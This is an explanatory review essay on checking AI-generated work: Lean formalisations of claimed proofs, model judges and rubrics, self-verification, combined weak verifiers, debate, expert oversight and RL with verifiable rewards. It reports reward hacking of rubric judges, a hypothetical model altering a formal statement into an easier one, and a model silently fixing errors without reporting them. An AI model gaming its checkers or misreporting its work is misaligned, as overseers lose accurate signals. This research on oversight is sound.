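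A manuscript can still contain errors after its result has been proved in Lean. If the model formalising the proof fixes a sign error without reporting it, the error stays in the manuscript. Lean also cannot check claims about how a result was produced, such as OpenAI's statement to Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

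The Kakeya conjecture is about how little space a thin needle needs to point in every direction. Mathematicians had proved it in up to three dimensions. OpenAI says its model proved a conjecture about waves that implies Kakeya's in every dimension, and it published the output for experts to examine. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* mentions a Lean proof for the Exponential Time Hypothesis but none for this result. Without one, specialists have to find any errors by reading the proof, as they would with a human one. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented attempts at ten research problems and said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

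The Exponential Time Hypothesis is, roughly, the claim that no algorithm can solve every case of 3-SAT, a restricted form of the SAT problem, much faster than exponential time. OpenAI's model found a disproof on 16 October, and the company verified it in Lean the next day, Enter.co reports. Here, too, the paper and the Lean code differ. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that Lean confirms a slightly weaker time limit than the paper's, but one that still refutes the hypothesis.

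NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reported that Anthropic had published a disproof with its own Lean version, and that both companies' proofs were still awaiting independent verification. A computer has already checked the proofs, but people still need to check the formal statement, which has to define what an algorithm is and how to count its steps. If the definition let one step do unlimited work, the theorem would be easy to prove and mean nothing. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, are organising a review with Ryan Williams. They have said that nobody should take their involvement as certification.

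### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

The Yang–Mills claim led to an open argument about what a proof checker settles. Yang–Mills theory underlies physicists' account of the electromagnetic and nuclear forces. Solving the Millennium problem requires a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence. It published few details and gave its 1,147-page written proof to a committee of five physicists.

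On 10 November the committee vouched for the theorem, having checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. It did not vouch for the written proof, which its members "do not claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the theorem is not the one the prize requires. The official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes proofs of "weak existence (compactness)" unless they also establish properties of the result. In a compactness argument, a mathematician constructs better and better approximations and shows that some of them must approach a limit, without necessarily learning much about that limit. Woit says OpenAI's proof is of this kind.

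Woit's posts are openly hostile to OpenAI, and other experts are more positive. Jaffe is on the committee, and Witten told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone", although he did not expect it to change how physicists work. But Woit's objection is about what the theorem means, so it would still stand if every line of the Lean code were valid, and settling it requires people who know the subject.

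The committee released the written proof later in November, after criticism of the secrecy. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit says the accompanying assessments mostly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. The assessments of OpenAI's further claims, about the theory of quarks and about an extension of the Standard Model of particle physics, were "highly incomplete".

Using AI to check the meaning of formal statements has gone badly at least once. Bastounis and colleagues recount that in spring 2026 Meta announced a translation of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Meta had relied mostly on AI models to judge whether the translations were faithful. Lean had accepted the code, but one Lean user looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and reported that he could not find a formalised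 statement without a fatal error.

Short formal statements about familiar objects are much less likely to contain errors. Epoch AI uses Lean to score AI systems on 68 open problems. It took the formal statements for 50 of them from a Google collection and had AI write the other 18, which are fairly simple. These have passed an initial review, though Epoch AI warns that errors may remain.

If experts settle the formal statement before the search begins, they have to check it only once, like an answer key, however many proofs the system tries. If the system can also change the statement, a large search may find a version that is easy to prove but means something else. This would be an exploit in the earlier sense, and the kernel cannot detect it.

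### How far do cheaper formalisations widen the checkable area?

Translating a proof into Lean used to be by far the most laborious part of checking it. *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026) cites an old rule of thumb of 40 hours of work per textbook page. Research papers take longer because they leave out more steps. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) estimates that formalising the Navier–Stokes paper by hand would take 132,800 person-hours, or 800 per page. GPT-6 Astra formalised it in 17 hours.

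Thakker calls this a fall in cost of about four orders of magnitude, but that compares hours of human work with elapsed time on an unknown number of machines. The saving in money may be far smaller. At $50 an hour, 132,800 hours of work would cost about $6.6 million. A reader who commented on Cook's post guessed that OpenAI had used $1–2 million of computing, which would make the machine only three to seven times cheaper, though the true figure for computing could be much lower. The gain in speed is more certain. One person would need about 66 years to do the same work full-time.

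OpenAI dates its written proof for Yang–Mills to 9 September and the end of the formalisation to 16 October, in an announcement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). The formalisation therefore took 37 days, more than 50 times as long as for Navier–Stokes, although the text is only about seven times as long. The difference may partly reflect how much computing OpenAI assigned to each, but it suggests that page counts are a poor guide to how much work formalisation takes.

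The price of formalising a proof determines what a system can use Lean for. If formalising a research proof costs $1 million, the system can afford to formalise only the final answer. OpenAI describes the Navier–Stokes formalisation as coming after the discovery. At $10 per proof, a system could formalise thousands of drafts and discard the bad ones, or check each lemma before building on it. Research mathematics would then have the kind of cheap, exact feedback that AlphaProof had on competition problems.

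People can already do more of this work without a large laboratory's budget. *Formalization of the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026) has a single author, who used ChatGPT and Claude to prepare and check the Lean code for a standard way of constructing solutions. The mathematics was already known, and the equations are much better understood in two dimensions than in three. But as more definitions and theorems are formalised, later formalisations become easier, provided the definitions are right.

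Easier formalisation helps most when the theorem is short and the definitions behind it are already well tested. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, as Bastounis and colleagues report, but a reader can check the theorem's statement in a minute: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Nobody has to read the proof to know that the theorem is true. Many problems in number theory and combinatorics have similarly simple statements. For Yang–Mills, people first have to agree on what it means for the theory to exist, and easier translation into Lean does little to help with that. In physics, a proof also shows only what follows from the equations, and experiments are needed to test whether the equations describe the world.

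## Can a checker be built where none exists?

A proof checker needs a formal statement, and most questions do not have one. No program can test whether medical advice is sound or a research plan is worth funding, so researchers have built substitute checkers out of language models, written criteria and people. A substitute can be far from perfect and still help, because filtering raises the share of correct answers whenever the checker is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one (T > F in the formula for accepted answers). Keeping T above F becomes harder once developers train a generator against the substitute.

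### Model judges and written rubrics

The simplest substitute is a model judge, a language model instructed to score an answer. Each check takes one call to the model, and thousands can run at once.

Judges do well when they have a correct answer to compare with. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used such a judge to grade factual answers, with a prompt adapted from the benchmark SimpleQA, whose grader sees the correct answer. The judge agreed with human annotators on 95 of 100 answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning, and it accepted none that they rejected. But even if all 100 answers had been wrong, the sample would be too small to rule out an F as high as 3%. The task was also easy, since the judge only had to recognise a known answer in different words.

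Without an answer key, a judge can reward superficial features that a generator learns to imitate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that raised a judge's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by finding wording the judge favoured, without any real improvement. The researchers also spent six rounds refining the instructions for a judge of code quality, comparing it with expert labels for 54 software repositories. This failed because the tuning fitted the judge to a subset of ten cases rather than to human judgement in general.

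A rubric replaces a judge's overall impression of an answer with a list of criteria that the judge can check one by one. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model writes the list from a reference answer and labels each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For a question about chest pain, an essential item might be that the answer says when to call an ambulance. The reward is typically the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

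Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such a checker remains during training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions, with rewards from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one that costs much more to run (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models marked the same answers against the same rubrics but did not affect training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had newly credited and measured how much of that credit all three panel members rejected.

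With the weak judge, the share of the model's apparent new gains that came from the judge's mistakes rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied the required claim without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the right point.

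A better judge cannot make up for an incomplete rubric. After a model was trained with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of medical questions when using the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something.

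The panel consists of models too, and it may share blind spots with the judges. It agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

Human experts judged rubric training more favourably in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025). A model wrote research plans, and a frozen copy of the same model graded them using a rubric that another model had extracted from a published paper on the same problem. The grader therefore had information that the generator lacked. After training, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons but judged it more feasible in only 36%.

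Automatic grading was a poor guide to individual plans. Cohen's κ between the experts' consensus and the consensus of three frontier models was 0.297, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both verdicts were equally common, the two groups would agree about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The training grader also became less reliable during training. After about 120 steps, its scores kept rising but a stronger model's scores no longer rose with them, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. The training grader rated the plans as increasingly economical in cost and effort, while the stronger model rated them as less and less so. The experts' doubts about feasibility suggest that the stronger model was right.

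Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words and stopped training early, which may partly explain why their results were better than those of Mahmoud and colleagues, whose model's answers grew much longer. It is difficult to know when to stop without a better grader, but Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't need one. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without it. This difference stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. Developers can use this signal to decide when to stop training, but not to correct the rubric.

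Rubrics can also supplement exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used exact checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open questions, and got better results than with either alone. In mathematics, a rubric can penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, which checking only the final answer would miss.

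### A model that checks its own answers

A model can also act as its own judge, in the hope that it recognises right answers more easily than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this helps. They had models answer each question 128 times and score every answer, and then discarded the answers with low scores. Their "generation-verification gap" is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all of them. For a single problem with hit rate π, the formula for accepted answers gives

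gap = π(1 − π)(T − F) / (Tπ + F(1 − π))

The gap is zero if the model accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, no matter how many answers it generates. Each check requires another model call, often with written reasoning, so checking an answer can take about as much compute as generating it.

On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for models of every size. On 4×4 sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained. Qwen2-72B's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. If the model were equally likely to solve every puzzle, this gain would mean that its approval multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 3.6. A few lines of ordinary code would check the same puzzles perfectly. These were base models from 2024, without later training in reasoning, and current models probably check sudoku much better. Still, the result shows that a task can be easy to check in theory but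 hard for a particular model to check.

Song and colleagues also retrained models on the accepted answers and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of different sizes. The answers also became less varied. With a few attempts per question, the models were more likely than before to produce a correct answer, but with many attempts they were less likely to. Song and colleagues suggest that the models fail to recognise rare correct answers, so retraining makes those answers rarer still.

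*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) helps explain the trivia result. The researchers taught models invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and tested the models throughout training. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, and the gap usually closed once they had seen the fact often enough. Self-checking can therefore help with facts a model recognises but can't yet recall, but not with facts it has never seen, and it adds little for facts the model knows well.

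Real facts showed the same pattern. GPT-5.4 recalled 50% of basketball scores from around 2013. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones, so T was 0.80, F was 0.12, and its approval multiplied the odds that a score was correct by almost seven. But the researchers supplied the false scores, and a model probably accepts its own wrong answers more often. This may be another reason why Song and colleagues found so little gain on trivia.

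Models make a different kind of error when facts change. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. More reasoning effort did not close the gap between recall and recognition in frontier models.

### Combining weak checkers

Several weak checkers can do better than one if they make different mistakes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2026) presents Weaver, a system that combines 33 model judges and reward models. Weaver estimates how reliable each checker is from very few labeled answers, then gives more weight to the more reliable ones.

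It does this by comparing how often the checkers agree. Suppose checker i accepts correct answers at rate Tᵢ and wrong ones at rate Fᵢ, and the checkers err independently of each other. Then the probability that checkers i and j both accept an answer is

π·TᵢTⱼ + (1 − π)·FᵢFⱼ

Weaver can count how often this happens without knowing which answers are right. The 33 checkers give 528 such pairs and 33 individual acceptance rates, but only 66 unknown error rates. Weaver estimates π from correct answers to 1% of the questions (five to ten), then finds the error rates that best fit the counts. To score an answer, it multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by Tᵢ/Fᵢ for each checker that accepts it and by (1 − Tᵢ)/(1 − Fᵢ) for each that rejects it. It leaves out the worst checkers.

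Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver on one set of mathematics problems and three sets of multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each question. The table shows average accuracy across the four sets.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of the ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
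| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect checker | 91.9% |

Weaver closed about four fifths of the gap between majority voting and a perfect checker, while a plain average of ten reward models barely beat taking the first answer. The paper also reports a gain of 18.3%, averaged across several alternative methods. Against majority voting alone, the gain in the table is 15.5 points.

The weak point is the assumption that checkers err independently. If each checker's acceptance doubles the odds that an answer is correct, ten independent checkers that all accept it multiply the odds by 1,024, but ten that always agree only double them. Weaver also treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so checkers that share a bias can get too much weight. Shared errors are common. Most of Iyengar's eight judges accepted the same wrong answers, and Davidson and colleagues found that the errors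 GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash made about share prices coincided more than twice as often as chance would predict. In Weaver, too, each added checker helped less than the one before.

Running all of Weaver's checkers on 100 answers takes about 35 billion billion operations per question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a small model to imitate Weaver's scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the small model kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance and added 0.57% to the computing needed to write the answers.

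These tests were fairly easy for Weaver, since the first answer was already right in two cases out of three. It had trouble with a set of harder competition problems, where few of the candidates were correct. The researchers used Weaver to choose among finished answers and did not train a generator against it, so it has not been tested under the training pressure that misled the rubric judges.

### Debate

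In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model, decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 and used complexity theory to show how it could extend what a judge can check. Alone, a judge limited to polynomial time can check a solution to a problem in NP if it comes with a short certificate. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

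Chess shows how this is possible. There is no known short proof that a given move is best, but if one debater says a move wins and the other denies it, they can play the game out. Each will choose the strongest moves available, so a single line of play settles the question, and the judge only has to check who won.

The judge doesn't need to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. If a circuit of s elementary operations can compute the answer, log s + 3 bits are enough. For a billion operations, the judge inspects 33 bits and the debaters do nearly all the work.

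*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) looks for forms of debate that require as few human judgements as possible. It represents people as a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. The theory takes those answers as given, so it cannot show whether people are judging correctly.

These results assume debaters who can always find the best argument. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this by splitting an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of them false. The honest debater may know the argument contains a mistake but be unable to find it, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. If the argument has 1,000 steps with one error, and the judge can examine only one step, a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the error.

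*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a remedy that changes the debaters' roles. A prover splits the question into subclaims, and an estimator only has to give a probability for each. The prover must then choose one probability and argue that it is too high or too low. This lets the estimator express doubt about an argument without knowing where the mistake is. If it gives each of 1,000 independent steps a 99.9% chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 37% chance. A prover who doesn't know which step is false will find it hard to show that any single estimate is far off.

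But the same estimates would defeat a correct argument with 1,000 steps. The method is therefore useful only if true answers have stable arguments, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat wrong arguments, which keeps F low, but it may also defeat sound ones, which would lower T.

Most experiments have had to use questions with known answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) applies debate to programming. A proposer writes a solution, a critic endorses or disputes it, and a judge rules on both after several rounds of discussion. The critic loses if it disputes a solution the judge finds correct, so it has no reason to object for the sake of objecting. The debate covers only whether the program gives the right output. Tests can often settle that, so success would be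 weak evidence that debate works for disputes over values or incomplete data.

### Human specialists

Experts can be better judges than any current model, but their time is limited. Goel and colleagues allotted 45 minutes for comparing each pair of plans, or 225 hours in total, and could run the comparisons only once, after they had finished developing the model.

Some questions also go beyond what any one expert knows. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* has each specialist rule out answers within their own field. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but can say that it isn't a heart disease. In the simplest case, a question has K options and the experts rule out one of the wrong ones at random. If they rule out the model's own answer in a share r of cases, its accuracy is

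accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)·r

With four options and r at 10%, the model's accuracy is 70%. This estimate needs about four times as many expert judgements to be as precise as one based on full expert answers. It also measures accuracy over many questions and usually can't confirm any single answer. The paper still reports that such partial judgements can guide the automatic design of an AI system.

Catalini and colleagues argue that human checking will become the scarce input that limits economic growth. In their model, computing power makes it ever cheaper to automate tasks, but checking still depends on human time and experience. Firms then have an incentive to release unchecked work, and using AI to check AI creates false confidence if the two share blind spots. The supply of experts may also shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing the junior tasks that AI is taking over. Murray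 reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, from research that the paper cites, that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 16%. The argument depends on checking remaining tied to human time. Rubrics, Weaver and debate are meant to reduce that dependence, but so far they have done so mainly where someone already had the answers.

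### Which methods add information about the truth?

A verdict that comes only from models depends on the question, the proposed answer and what the models learned in training. For a sudoku or a mathematical theorem, this is enough in principle, because the problem itself determines the answer. Self-checking, weighted combinations and debate can bring out conclusions that follow from existing knowledge but that a single attempt would miss. They cannot reveal whether an untested drug damages the liver if nothing in the models' training settles the question. More judges or a longer debate could make the models more confident about the drug but no more likely to be right.

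Answer keys and rubrics bring in information from outside the generator, but somebody had to gather it first. Goel and colleagues' rubrics came from papers reporting completed research. The few labelled questions that Weaver needs also supply outside information. Specialists can add what they know from experience but nobody has written down. Facts that nobody knows yet come from running the program, doing the experiment or waiting to see whether a forecast comes true.

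A weak checker can still reduce the number of slow tests. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 research plans, of which ten are good, and an expert needs 45 minutes to judge each one, or 750 hours for all of them. A model judge that passes 80% of good plans and 12% of bad ones would leave the expert eight good plans and about 119 bad ones, which would take 95 hours to read. If the generator then learned to get more bad plans past the judge, and half of them passed, the expert would need 377 hours to read about 500 plans, and still only eight would be good.

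## Can systems become superhuman without cheap checking?

Whether cheap checking is necessary depends largely on how generators become excellent. A model might do so by learning from human writing, transferring skills from tasks that are easy to check, or learning from people's immediate reactions.

### Learning from human text

Language models start by learning to predict the next word in human text, and nobody checks their answers at this stage. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that a model trained by imitation can still do better than the people it imitates. They trained a model to play chess from game transcripts, and it sometimes outplayed every player in them.

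The explanation is in how a model chooses a move. It gives each possible move a probability p, then plays that move with a chance proportional to p^(1/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest split evenly among five worse ones. At τ = 1 the model copies the players and finds the best move 40% of the time. This rises to 69% at τ = 0.5 and 96% at τ = 0.25. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low temperature can make a model outperform the sources it learned from.

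A low temperature works like a majority vote among the players, so it also amplifies any mistake that most of them make.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect skill denoising and describes two others. In skill selection, the model follows whichever source is expert on the question. In skill generalisation, it combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.

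Skill selection can give a model more breadth than any person, since hardly anyone is both a good cardiologist and a good tax lawyer, but it can't produce a better answer than the best expert's. Skill generalisation could in principle produce one. If one paper reports that a drug lowers a hormone, and another that the hormone worsens a disease, a model that has read both may be the first to suggest the drug as a treatment, though finding out whether the treatment works still takes a trial.

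Human text also contains the results of a lot of earlier checking. The chess players had learned from their wins and losses, and mathematicians publish few of their failed proofs. Imitation benefits from those checks but adds no new ones. AlphaGo Zero kept adding new checks by playing games against itself, and it overtook a network trained on experts' moves.

### How training with verifiable rewards works

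Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards adds new checks to what a model has learned from text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define its goal as the highest possible average reward over a set of problems, where a correct final answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. A common version, called GRPO, repeats these steps:

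1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A program compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs the code against tests, and gives the attempt a reward r of 1 or 0.
3. The training procedure computes each attempt's advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that problem.
4. It adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on the size of each change.

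If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue and colleagues compared the coverage of models before and after this training. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the untrained models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

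Few of these late successes seem to have been lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to 25 problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. They conclude that the training makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find, and often narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions did widen that range.

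Two smaller studies also found that the model could already solve most of the problems before training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 word problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts at each. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that training raised a one-billion-parameter model's first-attempt accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3%. They interpret this as better use of existing knowledge, because the untrained model could already solve 94.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. However, that share also rose, to 96.9%, so training did not narrow the range of problems the model could solve.

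Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that falling coverage can hide real gains. If a model gets one of eight attempts at a problem right, its success rate is probably near 1/8. Its coverage with 256 attempts is about 1 − (7/8)^256, or practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise coverage, but it does make the model's answers less varied, which can stop it from solving other problems.

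In one experiment, the last three quarters of training raised single-attempt accuracy on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model became able to solve some problems it had previously failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems it had not yet solved, its coverage on difficult benchmarks rose above the untrained model's.

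The best evidence for new abilities comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know what the model has seen before. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked a model to write programs for a sorting puzzle in a language they had invented. The model failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle, so a pass-or-fail reward had nothing to reinforce. They began by rewarding the share of test cases that each program passed, and later rewarded only programs that passed them all. For about 450 more training steps, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then it suddenly improved, and eventually solved every test puzzle. The partial rewards helped in the same way as the clicking dials on the six-digit lock.

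In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) designed a task in which they could check every step. Their model first learned to shorten strings of letters by single replacements. They then rewarded it only for ending on the right letter, and made the hardest problems too long to solve one replacement at a time. Before this second stage of training, the model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts each. Afterward, it solved them reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", the model replaced "bae" with "a" in one step. The researchers got a similar result when they trained an ordinary language model to simplify logic circuits.

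These gains have limits. Sun and colleagues' models did poorly on problems that needed an unfamiliar kind of strategy. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem required both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), training taught a model to solve chains of three to five subproblems, but only if it had already seen worked examples with two. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that both sides may be right, because training mainly sharpens skills on tasks the model can already do but may also add new ones near the edge of its competence.

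This dispute matters less to the necessity claim than it seems. A user without a checker gains little from a model that is right once in a hundred attempts, however high its coverage. If training raises that rate to 60%, the model becomes useful to that user, even if it learned no new solutions. The checks done in training partly replace the missing check at answer time. The more important question is whether this improvement extends to tasks that nobody could check during training either.

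### Does the skill transfer?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. They rewarded one copy for correct answers and had two others imitate a larger model's correct solutions. The rewarded copy also improved outside mathematics. Its average score rose from 30% to 51% on four tests of science, coding, planning and medicine, and from 46% to 53% on four tests of conversation, common sense, instruction-following and factual accuracy. On the second group of tests, the imitating copies fell to 29% and 21%. But all eight tests are scored automatically, so the results are only weak evidence about tasks with no agreed answer.

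*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also tested open-ended conversation. The researchers trained copies of a four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies were trained on mathematics with an exact check, and others on open-ended requests scored by a reward model that had been trained on human preferences and was never given a correct answer.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Harder mathematics (AIME) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
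|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics with an exact check | 79.8% | 14.3% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Open-ended requests with a reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Mathematics training helped conversation, but less than half as much as direct training did. An existing model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, did not close the gap, scoring only 30.3% on conversation. This fits the view in the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that automatic checks usually capture only a small part of what makes an answer good.

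More surprisingly, the reward model produced nearly the same improvement in mathematics and code as exact checks did, and fell behind only on the hardest problems. This counts against the idea that a model needs exact checks to improve at checkable tasks. However, the reward model was trained on a large collection of human judgements, so people had done the checking instead of a program.

The study is also limited because another AI model judged the conversations, and part of the gain may just be an untrained model learning to respond like an assistant. These models are also small and far below expert level. There is good evidence that skills transfer, but neither experiment shows transfer producing superhuman ability at a task without a check.

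### Human reactions as a signal

People can often say within a minute which of two answers they prefer, so their reactions are a fairly cheap check. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied persuasion, which depends entirely on such reactions. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000.

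The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching with the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person, and AI raised 21.3 pence more, which is over three times the canvassers' gain. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence.

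The AI models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. Across all groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

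Persuasion is a weaker counterexample to the necessity claim than it first appears. No program can decide whether an argument is persuasive, but people's reactions can show it within minutes. Those reactions are noisy, so a large search is expensive. Participants earned about £12 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about £2.80. Estimating a difference to within 1.5 points took roughly 1,000 conversations per group, or about £2,800 for each strategy tested. At that price, testing a million candidates, as FunSearch does, would cost £2.8 billion.

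Hackenburg and colleagues used general-purpose models without running a search on that scale, and based their prompts on strategies that earlier experiments had found effective. The models matched expert debaters even at human speed, apparently without large-scale training on measured persuasion. This is evidence against the strict claim that every expert-level ability needs its own cheap check. It is weaker evidence against the claim about narrow parts, because these models are already strong generators. Their developers may also have trained them on human preferences, which could reward some of the same skills.

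The effects on opinions had also faded five to ten months later, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for the human persuaders. A system trained on immediate reactions would learn from a proxy, because it takes months to find out whether a change of mind lasts, and longer to find out whether it made people better informed.

### A theoretical case for checking

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train a model. In the first, the model learns to imitate n correct solutions from an expert. In the second, the model writes n solutions itself and learns from labels that record whether and when each one reached the right answer. In both cases the model can use up to H tokens per answer. It scores nothing until it reaches the solution, then one point for each remaining token, so a fast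 solution scores almost H points.

Setlur and colleagues prove how far each method can fall short of the best expert, ignoring constants and logarithms:

- imitation falls short by at least H/√n in the worst case
- learning from checked attempts falls short by at most H/n

If n grows in step with H, the shortfall from imitation grows as √H, while the shortfall from training with rewards stays about constant. With H and n both at 10,000, the two figures are 100 and 1. At one million, they are 1,000 and 1. The difference arises because an expert's solutions vary in how directly they reach the answer. An imitator trained without rewards has no signal for which solutions are better, so it learns the indirect ones too.

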